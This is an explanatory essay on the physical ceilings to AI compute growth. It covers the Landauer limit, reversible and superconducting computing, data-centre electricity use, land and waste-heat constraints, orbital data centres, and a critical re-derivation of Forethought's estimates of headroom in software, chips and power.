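Antoine Bérut and colleagues confirmed the limit experimentally in 2012. They used a laser to hold a microscopic bead in one of two positions, which represented a bit, and erased the bit by forcing the bead into a chosen position. The slower they did this, the closer the heat released came to kT ln 2. *Bridging the Band Gap* (Tye, Hofmann and Stanley-Marbell, 2021) also cites a 2018 experiment that demonstrated a quantum version of the limit. Both experiments are good evidence for the physics of a single bit, but practical chips operate very far from the limit. Nvidia's Rubin uses about 10^-13 joules for an 8-bit operation, enough to erase 36 million bits at the limit.

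### Ten erasures per operation

Forethought converts erasures into FLOP by counting the bits each operation loses. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, so it loses 8 bits. Forethought adds a little for intermediate steps and rounds the total to 10. Dividing 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule by 10 gives 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J, which is 6.5 OOMs above its figure of 10^13 for today's chips. CMOS can gain only about 2 of those OOMs.

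Ordinary circuits lose much more than 10 bits, because they also discard information between the input and the output. Epoch AI describes a 4-bit multiplier with 16 AND gates, 8 full adders (which each add three bits) and 4 half adders (which each add two). The same layout for 8-bit numbers needs 64 AND gates, 48 full adders and 8 half adders. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (Demaine, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) calculates the bits a gate loses as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of possible inputs to possible outputs. By this rule, an AND gate or a full adder loses 1 bit and a half adder loses about 0.4, so the 8-bit multiplier loses about 115 bits.

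Adding the product to a 32-bit running total takes about 32 more full adders. The multiplication and addition together lose about 147 bits, or about 74 bits per FLOP, since they count as two FLOP.

Two other estimates are of similar size. Epoch AI counts 368 transistors in the 4-bit multiplier, rounds this down to 300, and assumes that about a tenth of them switch in each operation. This gives the minimum of 30 switches in its CMOS model, or 120 for an 8-bit multiplication under the square rule for precision. Tye and colleagues cite an estimate of about 1,000 gates for multiplying two 32-bit numbers and adding the result to a total. By the square rule, the 8-bit version would need about 60 gates, or 31 per FLOP.

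To lose only 10 bits, a circuit would have to keep its intermediate results and then clear them without losing information, which requires nearly reversible logic inside each operation. But designers who could build such logic could also use it across many operations. For example, a network layer that multiplies 8,192 inputs by an 8,192 × 8,192 grid of parameters takes 134 million FLOP. The parameters stay in memory, so the layer has to lose at most the 65,536 bits of its inputs, or about one bit for every 2,000 FLOP. Forethought's figure of 10 bits is therefore too low for ordinary logic, but it is not a physical minimum either.

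### Reliable bits

A bit also needs protection from thermal noise. The chance that noise flips it is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the height of the energy barrier between 0 and 1. If E is only kT ln 2, that chance is one half. If a chip handles 10^18 bits a second and its designers accept one error a second, they need a barrier of about 41 kT, or 60 times the Landauer limit. Epoch AI similarly allows 1 to 2 OOMs for reliable storage. Neural networks tolerate some errors, but even an error rate of one in a million requires a barrier about 20 times the limit.

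Ordinary chips discharge their transistors suddenly, which turns this energy into heat each time a transistor switches. The table shows how much the 60-fold allowance and the number of lost bits matter.

| Bits lost per 8-bit FLOP | Energy per lost bit | FLOP/J | OOMs above 10^13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (Forethought) | kT ln 2 | 3.5 × 10^19 | 6.5 |
| 31 (32-bit estimate, scaled down) | kT ln 2 | 1.1 × 10^19 | 6.0 |
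| 74 (gate by gate) | kT ln 2 | 4.7 × 10^18 | 5.7 |
| 10 (Forethought) | 60 × kT ln 2 | 5.8 × 10^17 | 4.8 |
| 74 (gate by gate) | 60 × kT ln 2 | 7.8 × 10^16 | 3.9 |

The last row is the most realistic for irreversible logic, although it still leaves out wires and control circuits. It is nearly 2 OOMs above Epoch AI's central CMOS limit for 8-bit numbers. If leading chips kept improving by 40 per cent a year, they would gain 3.9 OOMs in about 27 years and 6.5 OOMs in about 45. Forethought's figure therefore makes most sense as an upper bound for chips that use reversible logic within each operation. DeBenedictis and colleagues point out that accepting the Landauer limit does not mean claiming that anyone can reach it.

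### Speed and cooling

Bérut's bead came close to the limit only when the erasure was slow, and the same is true of circuits. Markov's 2014 review, *Limits on fundamental limits to computation*, notes that faster computation takes more energy. A developer can make up for slow chips by running more of them, but the extra chips cost far more than the electricity they save. This would be worthwhile only if chips became much cheaper relative to energy.

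Cooling looks like an easier way to save energy, because the Landauer limit is proportional to temperature. Liquid nitrogen lowers it by a factor of less than 5, as Demaine and colleagues note. But someone then has to run a refrigerator. Even a perfect one, moving heat Q from a chip at temperature T_c to a room at temperature T_h, brings the total energy to

Q × T_h/T_c

If Q is kT_c ln 2, the total is kT_h ln 2, which is the limit at room temperature, so the refrigerator uses all the energy that the cold chip saves.

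Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, reports that a superconducting memory bit can flip at −269 °C (about 4 kelvin) for an estimated five times the minimum energy. If that minimum is the Landauer limit at 4 kelvin, a flip takes about 2 × 10^-22 joules. Cooling the bit with a perfect refrigerator would raise the total to 1.4 × 10^-20 joules, or five times the limit at room temperature, and a real refrigerator would use much more. Amir warns that refrigeration considerably shrinks the bit's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips.

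Cold can still help indirectly. Superconducting wires have no resistance to a steady current, and less thermal noise allows lower voltages. A computer in space could also release its heat at a low temperature without a refrigerator. But at half the temperature, each square metre of radiator gives off a sixteenth as much heat, so the radiators would have to be very large.

### Logic that keeps its information

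The Landauer limit doesn't apply to steps that lose no information. IEEE's *Reversible Computing* defines a computation as reversible if each output could have come from only one input. The Toffoli gate is a reversible replacement for AND. It takes three bits, passes the first two through unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Computers can carry out any calculation with such gates.

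But leftover bits pile up, and erasing them at the end would use as much energy as erasing them along the way. Charles Bennett of IBM found a solution in 1973. As Works in Progress describes it, the computer finishes the calculation, copies the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards until its memory returns to its original state.

This works well for the main calculation in a neural network, adding the product a × b to a running total. A reversible circuit computes the product in blank memory and adds it to the total. It then runs the multiplication backwards, using a and b, to clear the product. The whole step takes about two multiplications instead of one and leaves nothing behind. Subtracting a × b would undo it. (Totals must be exact for this to work, since rounding them discards information.)

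Other programs are harder to convert. According to Demaine and colleagues, early general methods either squared the memory required or made running time grow exponentially, though later ones allow compromises between the two. They consider the general methods to take too much time or memory, so they look for better versions of particular algorithms instead. One of their examples finds the shortest routes between every pair of V points by repeated matrix multiplication. Their partly reversible version erases about V times fewer bits than the ordinary one and uses time and memory of the same order.

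Preparing blank memory also takes energy. Takahashi and Hayashi show that a reversible computer can appear to store information with almost no heat if it is given memory already set to zero. Once that memory is full, the computer has to reverse its work or use energy to erase the memory. Correcting random errors also takes energy, because it removes information about which errors occurred. A working reversible computer would therefore release some heat, although physics sets no fixed minimum for each operation.

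### Reversible circuits so far

Reversible logic saves energy only in circuits that move charge gently, which engineers call adiabatic. Charging a wire suddenly to a voltage V wastes CV²/2, where C is the wire's capacitance. Raising the voltage gradually over a time t wastes only about

CV² × RC/t

where R is the resistance. If t is 20 times RC, the loss is a tenth of what it would be with sudden charging. To recover the charge just as gently, the circuit needs another signal that still indicates whether the wire holds a 0 or a 1. That is why the logic has to preserve its information.

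Michael Frank and Tom Knight built processors with adiabatic circuits at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1990s. From October 2012, commercial processors made by AMD used ordinary logic but distributed the clock signal with what Demaine and colleagues describe as essentially an adiabatic circuit, which reduced overall energy use by 24 per cent.

The most prominent recent test chip is Ice River, from the London company Vaire. Its on-chip power supply puts energy into the logic and recovers part of it for the next operation. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* compares the power supply to a pendulum rather than a hammer. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, Ice River achieved an energy-recovery factor of 1.77 for a group of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, at 500 megahertz. The adder's factor agrees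 with the saving of around 30 per cent that TechRadar's *More like a pendulum than a hammer* reports.

A factor of 1.41 is a gain of 0.15 orders of magnitude. Vaire made the chip with 22-nanometre technology, several generations behind today's best, so the gain is relative to similar circuits, not to a chip like Rubin. Hannah Earley, Vaire's chief technology officer, told eeNews Europe that the company had deliberately kept the logic simple and unoptimised, and that a second chip would aim for competitive performance.

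Vaire's claims have little independent confirmation. In May 2025, Kahn (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Vaire's early tests suggested it could halve electricity use for many computations, but that nobody had independently verified them. The recovery factors for Ice River also come from Vaire. t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (2026) still calls the device promising and says that further demonstrations must follow. Vaire says it has a "deep belief that all computation will be reversible in 15 years".

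Superconducting circuits have cut energy use even further below usual levels, though only in simple devices. *Demonstration of Superconductor Shift Registers with Energy Dissipation Below Landauer's Thermodynamic Limit* (Tolpygo, Golden and Semenov, 2025) reports working circuits that pass a row of bits from cell to cell while dissipating less than kT ln 2. The registers don't lose any bits, so the result is consistent with Landauer's principle. A processor also has to combine bits, however, and the refrigerator that cools the circuits still needs power.

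Researchers disagree about how far this can go. In slides, Frank, by then at Sandia National Laboratories, describes the potential as "almost unlimited" and the remaining challenges as difficult but not insurmountable. Markov is much more sceptical, writing that earlier superconducting circuits below the limit apparently failed to scale up, and that conventional chips lose 30 to 60 per cent of their energy in wires and the amplifiers along them. Even if reversible logic eliminated every other loss, such chips would become only 1.7 to 3.3 times as energy-efficient. Adiabatic circuits can in principle recover the charge on wires too, and Ice River's higher factor for capacitors is some evidence for this. But Ice River's gain is no larger than Markov's objection allows.

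Computing with light can also avoid erasing information at each step, because interference between light beams is reversible. Tye and colleagues discuss an optical neural network with a theoretical minimum of 5 × 10^-20 joules per multiplication and addition, about one-sixtieth of the bound for a 32-bit digital circuit. However, supplying the network's parameters electrically takes an estimated 10^-15 joules per multiplication and addition, 20,000 times that minimum. The whole system would achieve about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/J, only slightly more than the 8-bit CMOS limit, although its designers expected existing technology to reduce the energy needed to supply parameters.

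### Thermodynamic computing

Thermodynamic chips compute with thermal noise, which ordinary chips use energy to overcome. Designers connect the components so that random fluctuations move them between states with the probabilities the calculation requires. Reading the states gives random samples. Some AI methods need large numbers of these samples, which an ordinary chip has to produce by arithmetic.

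The British research agency ARIA announced one such chip, Normal Computing's CN101, in *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026), and presented the work as a response to AI's rapidly growing demand for computing power. A working chip shows that the company can manufacture the design, but not how much energy it saves. Measuring that would require comparing the joules used per sample of a given accuracy by the chip and its surrounding digital electronics with those used by a GPU running the best method for the same task. FLOP/J is a poor measure here because the chip replaces arithmetic with a physical process.

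Results for related devices give some reason for caution. In 2021, Tye and colleagues surveyed machine-learning hardware based on new devices, including probabilistic bits, which switch at random between 0 and 1 with a chosen probability. They found that this hardware generally performed worse than digital CMOS and saw no trend of improvement, though their survey was too early to cover CN101. The Landauer limit also applies to thermodynamic chips. These chips need no extra energy to generate noise, but they erase information when they reset their components for the next problem or overwrite old results.

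### Quantum bounds on speed

Quantum mechanics limits the speed of even a computer that erases nothing. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin showed that a system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy can pass through at most about 2E/h distinct states a second. Here h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds, so the bound is 3.0 × 10^33 states a second for each joule.

*Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (Özkural, 2015) gives a similar number, 3.32 × 10^33, as a limit in operations per joule, but the joule here is energy the computer contains, not energy it uses up. An ideal reversible computer could keep the same joule and perform another 3 × 10^33 operations in the next second. The limit therefore has different units from the 10^13 FLOP/J of today's chips, so the 20 OOM gap between the two numbers doesn't measure headroom in energy efficiency.

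The bound is too high to matter for present chips. A bit with an energy of only kT ln 2 at room temperature could change state up to 8.7 × 10^12 times a second, about 4,700 times the clock rate of an H100. Thermal noise, resistance and heat removal all become problems at much lower speeds.

Seth Lloyd applied the bound to a computer that turns all its mass into energy. One kilogram corresponds to 9 × 10^16 joules, and Özkural cites Lloyd's result as 10^51 operations per second on 10^31 bits. Hans Bremermann had earlier derived a comparable limit of mc²/h, which is about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second for a kilogram.

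These calculations assume that a designer can use all of the energy and control every state the matter can take. Matter with that much free energy would be as hot as a thermonuclear explosion, and nobody has proposed a way to program it or to remove its errors fast enough. Nearly all of the 9 × 10^16 joules in a one-kilogram chip is in the mass of its atomic nuclei, which take no part in the computation.

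## How many chips the available energy could run

Forecasters who study physical limits measure the quantity of chips by the power they draw. A Rubin draws more than twice as much power as an H100 and does more work with each joule, so a simple count would treat unequal chips as equal. Measuring quantity in watts accounts for the difference in power, and FLOP/J accounts separately for the difference in efficiency. One gigawatt (10^9 watts) could run about 220,000 Rubin chips with the overheads that Epoch AI reports for AI data centres, or 400,000 with Nvidia's lower overheads.

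### Data centres today

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* from the International Energy Agency (IEA). That is an average of 55 gigawatts. The IEA put the 2024 figure at 415 TWh, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centre demand then grew by 17 per cent while world demand grew by 3 per cent, so the share in 2025 was about 1.7 per cent.

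Much of this electricity runs ordinary computing, such as video streaming and payments. The IEA also reports that AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, which allows a rough estimate of AI's share. If other data centres didn't grow at all, AI-focused ones must have used about 44 per cent of the 2025 total. If the others grew by 12 per cent, the average for all data centres since 2017, the share was only about 17 per cent. These shares amount to 82 to 211 TWh, or 9 to 24 gigawatts, with a midpoint of 17. The estimate leaves out AI that runs in ordinary data centres. Sharma assumes that AI accounted for 5 to 30 per cent of data-centre computing in 2024. Sharma also describes a few hundred megawatts as comparable to one site in Stargate, OpenAI's building programme, so 17 gigawatts would power several dozen sites of that size.

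Installed AI capacity has roughly doubled each year. The IEA uses satellites to track cutting-edge data centres designed for AI, and finds that their capacity more than tripled in 18 months, which means it at least doubled in a year. Epoch AI's figure of 2.6-fold yearly growth in computing capacity implies that power draw grew about 1.9-fold, if chips became 1.4 times as efficient over that year. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips, which Davidson and colleagues use as a proxy for the number of chips, doubled about every 12 months.

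Electricity use has grown more slowly than capacity, partly because operators fill new data centres with servers gradually. The IEA expects growth to slow. It expects all data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, and AI-focused ones to use three times as much as in 2025, which is growth of only about 25 per cent a year.

### Rebuilding the 5 and 9 OOMs

Forethought estimated that data centres used 1 to 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity and assumed that AI used 10 to 20 per cent of that, or 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world total. It supposed that AI's share could rise 100-fold, to between 10 and 30 per cent, and that solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy capture about 3,000-fold. Together, these would be a 300,000-fold increase, or 5.5 OOMs, which the note rounds down to 5. Capturing all the sun's output would add another factor of a billion, or 9 OOMs.

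The table shows how far AI's power use in 2025 was below several larger flows of energy.

| Flow of energy | Power (watts) | OOMs above AI's use in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-focused data centres, 2025 | about 1.7 × 10^10 | 0 |
| All data centres, 2025 | 5.5 × 10^10 | 0.5 |
| World electricity | 3.3 × 10^12 | 2.3 |
| World energy use, including fuels | 2.0 × 10^13 | 3.1 |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10^17 | 7.0 |
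| The sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^26 | 16.4 |

Forethought's calculation mixes electricity with total energy. AI's starting share is a share of electricity, but "energy capture" also includes the fuel that people burn in cars, boilers and factories. Electricity is about a sixth of the total, and the factor of 3,000 could apply to either. Multiplying today's electricity use by 3,000 gives about 10^16 watts, or 6 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth, while multiplying total energy use gives 6 × 10^16 watts, or 35 per cent. If AI received 10 to 30 per cent of this larger amount, its headroom would be 6.3 OOMs rather than 5.5.

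A more recent starting share lowers the estimate. Seventeen gigawatts is about 0.5 per cent of world electricity. The logarithmic midpoint of Forethought's range for AI's final share is 17 per cent, so AI's share can rise about 34-fold instead of 100-fold. Counting from 2025, the headroom on Earth is therefore 5.0 OOMs if the factor of 3,000 applies to electricity and 5.8 if it applies to all energy. Another year of 50 per cent growth would reduce either figure by 0.2 OOMs.

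The 9 OOMs for the sun's output are slightly low. The sun emits 2.2 billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, which is already 9.3 OOMs, and Forethought's Earth-based limit is only part of the sunlight that reaches Earth. If AI received 17 per cent of the sun's output, it would use 15.6 OOMs more power than in 2025, whereas Forethought's two steps add up to 14.5.

### Land

If AI's power use grew by 5 OOMs from its 2025 level, it would reach 1.7 × 10^15 watts. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates that 100 gigawatts of solar-powered data centres would need 5,000 to 10,000 square kilometres of land, mainly for the panels. That is 10 to 20 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. At this density, AI would need 85 to 170 million square kilometres, compared with Earth's total land area of 149 million.

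Solar panels covering one per cent of the land, an area about the size of Mongolia, would supply 1.5 to 3 × 10^13 watts. That is roughly as much power as people use today for all purposes, and it would give AI about 3 OOMs more power. Better cells and tighter packing could increase the yield several times, since sunlight above the atmosphere averages 340 watts per square metre of Earth's surface. Panels could also float at sea.

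At 4 or 5 OOMs, solar farms would compete with most other uses of land. Asimov Press' *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* estimates that human use of sunlight, nearly all of it through crops, equals about 11 per cent of the energy that goes into wild photosynthesis. Panels over a large fraction of the land would take far more sunlight than that. Panels in deserts may do some good, since their shade can increase plant growth in dry places, according to Forethought.

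### Waste heat

Fusion plants and satellites that beam power to the ground could avoid the need for land, but both would add heat to Earth, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate that this heat now averages 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts from the human-caused part of the greenhouse effect.

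To work out the warming from a larger amount, they set the energy Earth gains equal to the energy it radiates, which rises with the fourth power of temperature. The result is

ΔT = T × [(1 + 4Q/((1 − A) × S))^(1/4) − 1]

Here ΔT is the warming, T is the present surface temperature (288 kelvin), and Q is the added heat per square metre. A is the fraction of sunlight that Earth reflects, about 0.3, and S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre. The table applies the formula to energy from fusion or space.

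| Energy use | Power (watts) | Added heat (W/m²) | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| World energy use today | 2.0 × 10^13 | 0.04 | 0.01 °C |
| AI at 5 OOMs above 2025 | 1.7 × 10^15 | 3.3 | 1 °C |
| 3,000 times today's electricity | 10^16 | 20 | 6 °C |
| 3,000 times today's total energy | 6 × 10^16 | 118 | 30 °C |

The formula omits climate feedbacks, so it probably underestimates warming. When Balbi and Lingam tested it on heat from cities and industry in the United States and Europe in 2100, it gave 0.36 °C, compared with 0.44 to 0.54 °C from a detailed climate model. They cite research suggesting that 6 °C of rapid warming could cause a global collapse of biodiversity, and that 12 °C would make large regions uninhabitable for most mammals, including people. AI could therefore use 5 OOMs more power with about 1 °C of warming if it took nearly all the new energy, which would require the rest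 of the economy to grow much less than AI. If AI took only 17 per cent of the new energy, total power use would be 10^16 watts and the warming would be severe.

Solar panels on the ground cause less heating because most of the sunlight they use would have warmed Earth anyway. They add heat only if they reflect less light than whatever they cover. Perfectly black panels over the whole planet would warm it by about 27 °C. Balbi and Lingam calculate that solar power could cause as little as 30 per cent of the heating from fusion, but this assumes panels that convert all the light they absorb into electricity. A black panel that is 20 per cent efficient, on ground of average reflectivity, would add 1.5 joules of heat for each joule of electricity, while a fusion plant that turned half its energy into electricity would add 2 joules. Solar power's advantage therefore depends on efficient panels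 and dark ground.

### Data centres in orbit

Computers in orbit would radiate their waste heat into space and send only data to the ground. In an orbit that follows the line between day and night, a solar panel gets nearly constant sunlight. Forethought estimates that such a panel produces 3 to 5 times as much energy as it would at a good site on Earth. Google's figure is nearly 8 times, according to KALW's *Google’s Project Suncatcher aims to put data centers in space* (2026).

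Cooling takes a large area because a satellite has no air or water to carry heat away. Forethought calculates that a two-sided radiator at 20 °C gets rid of 633 watts per square metre. A commenter in the forum discussion *Will we really put data centers in space* pointed out that this undercounts the heat a radiator absorbs from Earth, and corrected the figure to 522 watts. At that rate, one gigawatt needs about 1.9 square kilometres of radiator, about half the 3.7 square kilometres of solar panels it would need at 20 per cent efficiency. Nobody has flown radiators as light as those Forethought envisions, which would handle 13 to 28 times more heat per kilogram than those on the International Space Station.

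Very little AI hardware is in orbit so far. Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a 60-kilogram satellite with one H100 in 2025. China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 working satellites and has run Alibaba's Qwen3 model in orbit. Google launched a prototype for its research programme, Project Suncatcher, on 1 October 2026. According to The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?*, the prototype carries four of Google's AI chips and solar arrays rated at around one kilowatt. *Google is taking the data center race off-planet* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the experiments will last a year.

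Most plans are far larger. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (Bargatin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that strings computers and solar panels along a tether to provide 2 to 20 megawatts. In January 2026, SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to operate up to a million data-centre satellites at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 kilometres. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes SpaceX calling the system the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that uses all the energy of its star. The notice invites comments and does not approve the plan. SpaceX also asked for an exemption from the usual deadlines for launching satellites, so the application doesn't commit it to a building schedule.

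According to Space Connect, SpaceX calculated in its application that launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, at 100 kilowatts per tonne, would add 100 gigawatts of computing a year. KALW quotes an environmental group's statement to the FCC that refers to satellites of 4 tonnes each. At 100 kilowatts per tonne, a million of these would provide 400 gigawatts.

| System | Status | Power | OOMs relative to AI's use in 2025 |
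|---|---|---|---|
| Google's prototype | in orbit | about 1 kW | −7.2 |
| Tethered data centre | design | 2 to 20 MW | −3.9 to −2.9 |
| Forethought's slow scenario, 2031 | forecast | 4 GW | −0.6 |
| Forethought's fast scenario, 2030 | forecast | 100 GW | +0.8 |
| SpaceX's million satellites | application | about 400 GW | +1.4 |

Even SpaceX's full plan would use only about a millionth of a billionth of the sun's output. The plan's figure of 100 kilowatts per tonne looks optimistic. By Forethought's figures, solar arrays like those on SpaceX's Starlink satellites produce 91 watts per kilogram, so arrays producing 100 kilowatts would weigh more than a tonne even without chips or radiators. Forethought's scenarios imply about 24 kilowatts per tonne if each rocket carries 150 tonnes.

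Launches are the main cost of orbital data centres apart from the chips. Reaching orbit now costs about $1,500 a kilogram, and Forethought estimates that orbital data centres could compete with those on the ground if that fell to around $100. At that price, a one-gigawatt data centre would cost about $35 billion over five years in orbit, compared with $37 billion to $43 billion on Earth. Google expects orbital data centres to become feasible around 2035 if launch costs fall to about $200 a kilogram.

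US regulators currently allow SpaceX's Starship rocket 145 launches a year, enough for about half a gigawatt. Raising that limit by much may meet environmental objections. The astronomer Aaron Boley told KALW that putting a tonne in orbit takes 10 to 30 tonnes of fuel, and that the exhaust could pollute the upper atmosphere. At that ratio, launching SpaceX's million tonnes a year would take 10 to 30 million tonnes of fuel.

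Orbital computing may also add little to training compute at first. Training requires chips to exchange data constantly, and the laser links between today's satellites are far too slow for this. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) proposes shortening the links by flying 81 satellites in a cluster with a radius of one kilometre. Google plans to test such links with two satellites in 2027. Nobody can replace a failed chip in orbit, either. If 9 per cent of the chips failed each year, as in one of Meta's clusters on the ground, a data centre would lose about 38 per cent of its computing power in five years.

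### Collecting all the sun's output

Capturing everything the sun emits would require collectors on every side of it. At 100 kilowatts per tonne and 20 per cent efficiency, SpaceX's satellites would weigh about 2.7 kilograms per square metre of panel. A complete shell of them at Earth's distance from the sun would have a mass of about 7.6 × 10^23 kilograms, more than twice that of Mercury. It would convert only a fifth of the captured energy into electricity, which takes 0.7 off the 9 OOMs.

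Heat would be a problem as well. A closed shell can lose heat only outward, and at Earth's distance from the sun its outer surface would have to be at about 120 °C to radiate all the energy it absorbed. Today's chips automatically slow down at around 85 °C. Lowering the surface to 40 °C would require a shell 1.6 times as wide, with 2.5 times the mass. A shell closer to the sun would need less material but would be even hotter. A swarm of this kind is physically possible, but it would need much lighter collectors, heat-tolerant chips and the raw material of a planet.

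### Factories, memory and minerals

Available energy limits how many chips people could run, but they would also have to make those chips. Forethought estimates that the computing hardware for one gigawatt costs $25.6 billion. At that price, hardware for 1.7 × 10^15 watts would cost about $4 × 10^16, several hundred times the world's yearly economic output, and operators would need to replace it every few years. Prices would presumably fall a long way first, but 5 OOMs more chips would still require a far larger industrial economy as well as more power stations.

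Supply is already tight. The IEA reports a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 per cent in 2025. A few producers, notably China, supply the critical minerals for advanced power electronics.

Power supplies and chip factories can take much longer to build than data centres. xAI brought its Memphis data centre into service in 122 days, but developers in many parts of the United States wait up to five years for a grid connection. Many plan to burn gas on site instead. The IEA calculates that a reliable on-site gas supply needs 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than the data centre uses. A new chip factory takes years to build, as Davidson and colleagues point out, and expanding production much further also requires building more of the machines these factories use.

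Davidson and colleagues think robots could eventually remove much of this delay. If robots can build every part of the supply chain, including more robots, then twice as many robots can build twice as much. They acknowledge that scarce materials could take more and more work to extract, but argue that innovation has more than made up for this in the past. They cite fruit flies as evidence that computing hardware can multiply quickly, since the number of flies, and therefore of fly brains, can double in days. They concede that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software and that general-purpose chips may take longer to make.

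Energy would still limit the speed of such an expansion. *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* points out that a solar-powered economy can't grow faster than its panels generate the energy used to make them. If a panel takes a year to generate that much energy, it can't power the production of a second panel in less than a year, even if nothing else limits production. Growing that fast would also leave none of the panel's energy for running chips during that year.

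## Adding the three headrooms, and what could stop growth earlier

Forethought adds 13 OOMs for software, 6 for chips and 5 for power to get 24. Capturing all the sun's output would add 9 more, for a total of 33. The lower totals of 23 and 32 appear in a version of the note in which Forethought puts software at 9 to 15 OOMs, with a midpoint of 12. Forethought also rounded the figures for chips and power down by about half an OOM each.

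The table carries the ranges through, using the older and wider range for software of 9 to 17 OOMs.

| Case | Software | Chips | Power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: CMOS chips, energy captured on Earth | 9 | 2 | 5 | 16 |
| Central, energy captured on Earth | 13 | 6 | 5 | 24 |
| Central, all the sun's output | 13 | 6 | 14 | 33 |
| High: Landauer limit, all the sun's output | 17 | 6.5 | 14.5 | 38 |

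With 15 OOMs for software, the high case is 36. The range from 16 to 38 spans 22 OOMs, of which 9.5 come from power, 4.5 from chips and 8 from software. The power and chip portions depend mostly on which limit the forecaster chooses to count. Only the software portion reflects uncertainty about a single quantity, so the range is not a confidence interval.

Other defensible inputs widen the range further. The total is only 10 OOMs if software contributes 5, chips 2 and power 3 (what solar panels on one per cent of the land could supply). It rises to about 42 if software contributes 20, chips 6.5 and power 15.6. Reversible computing could exceed that, since it has no fixed minimum energy per operation.

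### Whether the headrooms are independent

Adding the headrooms assumes that progress on one leaves the others unchanged. Davidson and colleagues expect better chips to allow more software progress, because researchers can write software for the new designs and for the larger scale. For example, the advantage of transformers over LSTMs seems to grow in proportion to compute to the power of 0.42. If a future invention behaved the same way over a much longer range, 11 OOMs of extra physical compute would add 4.6 OOMs to its software multiplier, and the simple sum would be too low.

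Low-precision arithmetic has the opposite effect, because forecasters can count it twice. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) lists quantization, or storing a model's numbers in fewer bits, among the software methods that let a model think faster. The same change raises a chip's FLOP/J. Shorter numbers account for up to 0.94 OOMs of the FLOP/J gain between 16-bit numbers on an H100 and 4-bit numbers on Rubin. A forecaster who measures software by speed or cost would include those OOMs in both terms.

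If chips become more efficient but no faster, it also takes more of them to use the same amount of power. At Forethought's limit of 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J, a chip as fast as Rubin at 8 bits would draw only 0.6 milliwatts. Using 5 OOMs more power than AI did in 2025 would then take about 3 × 10^18 such chips, or 360 million for every person alive. The number of chips would have to rise by about 12 OOMs, compared with 5 for power. Faster chips would reduce that number, but chips come close to the energy limit only when they run slowly.

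The best software might not suit the most efficient chips, either. A chip near the CMOS limit would need to use each number thousands of times after fetching it from memory, so a learning method that used each number only once would lose most of that efficiency. Some of these effects would raise the combined headroom and others would lower it, and nobody has estimated their combined size.

### How long each headroom would last

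The next table shows how many years each headroom would last at a constant growth rate. The chip rate is the long-run rate for GPUs, and the power rate is the 2025 growth in electricity use by AI-focused data centres.

| Component | Headroom (OOMs) | Rate | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 13 | 3-fold a year | 27 |
| Software | 13 | 10-fold a year | 13 |
| Chips, to the CMOS limit | 2.3 | doubling every 2.7 years | 21 |
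| Chips, to the Landauer limit | 6.5 | doubling every 2.7 years | 58 |
| Power, captured on Earth | 5 | 50 per cent a year | 28 |
| Power, all the sun's output | 14 | 50 per cent a year | 80 |

The 5 OOMs of headroom in power would last 52 years at growth of 25 per cent a year, the slower rate that the IEA expects up to 2030.

If software improved tenfold a year, it would reach its limit after 13 years. By then chips would have gained 1.4 OOMs and power 2.3, so effective compute would have grown by 16.7 of the 24 OOMs. Its growth would then drop from 1.3 OOMs a year to 0.3. The order in which the three headrooms run out depends on how fast software improves. At threefold a year, the software headroom would last about as long as the headroom for power on Earth.

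None of these rates is likely to stay constant. Gains usually get harder to find as a technology approaches its limit, and past rates depended on a rapidly growing research effort. Tadepalli cites estimates that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year. At that pace, a company with 1,000 researchers would have to employ the entire world population within 19 years.

Training compute has also grown faster than chips and power can explain. Epoch AI finds that it rose 4.4-fold a year, while the world's AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. If both rates are typical, single training runs have been using a larger share of the world's chips or running for longer, by a combined factor of 1.7 a year. Continuing at that rate would mean a hundredfold increase in under nine years, which is hardly possible given the limited supply of idle chips and how long developers will wait for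 a run to finish.

The rates could also rise, if AI systems take over the research.

### Three feedback loops

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could speed up its own progress. In the software loop, AI systems improve training methods and data, which leads to better AI systems. In the chip technology loop, AI systems do the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC and ASML, which makes machines for chip factories. In the chip production loop, robots build and run the factories, and mine and transport the raw materials.

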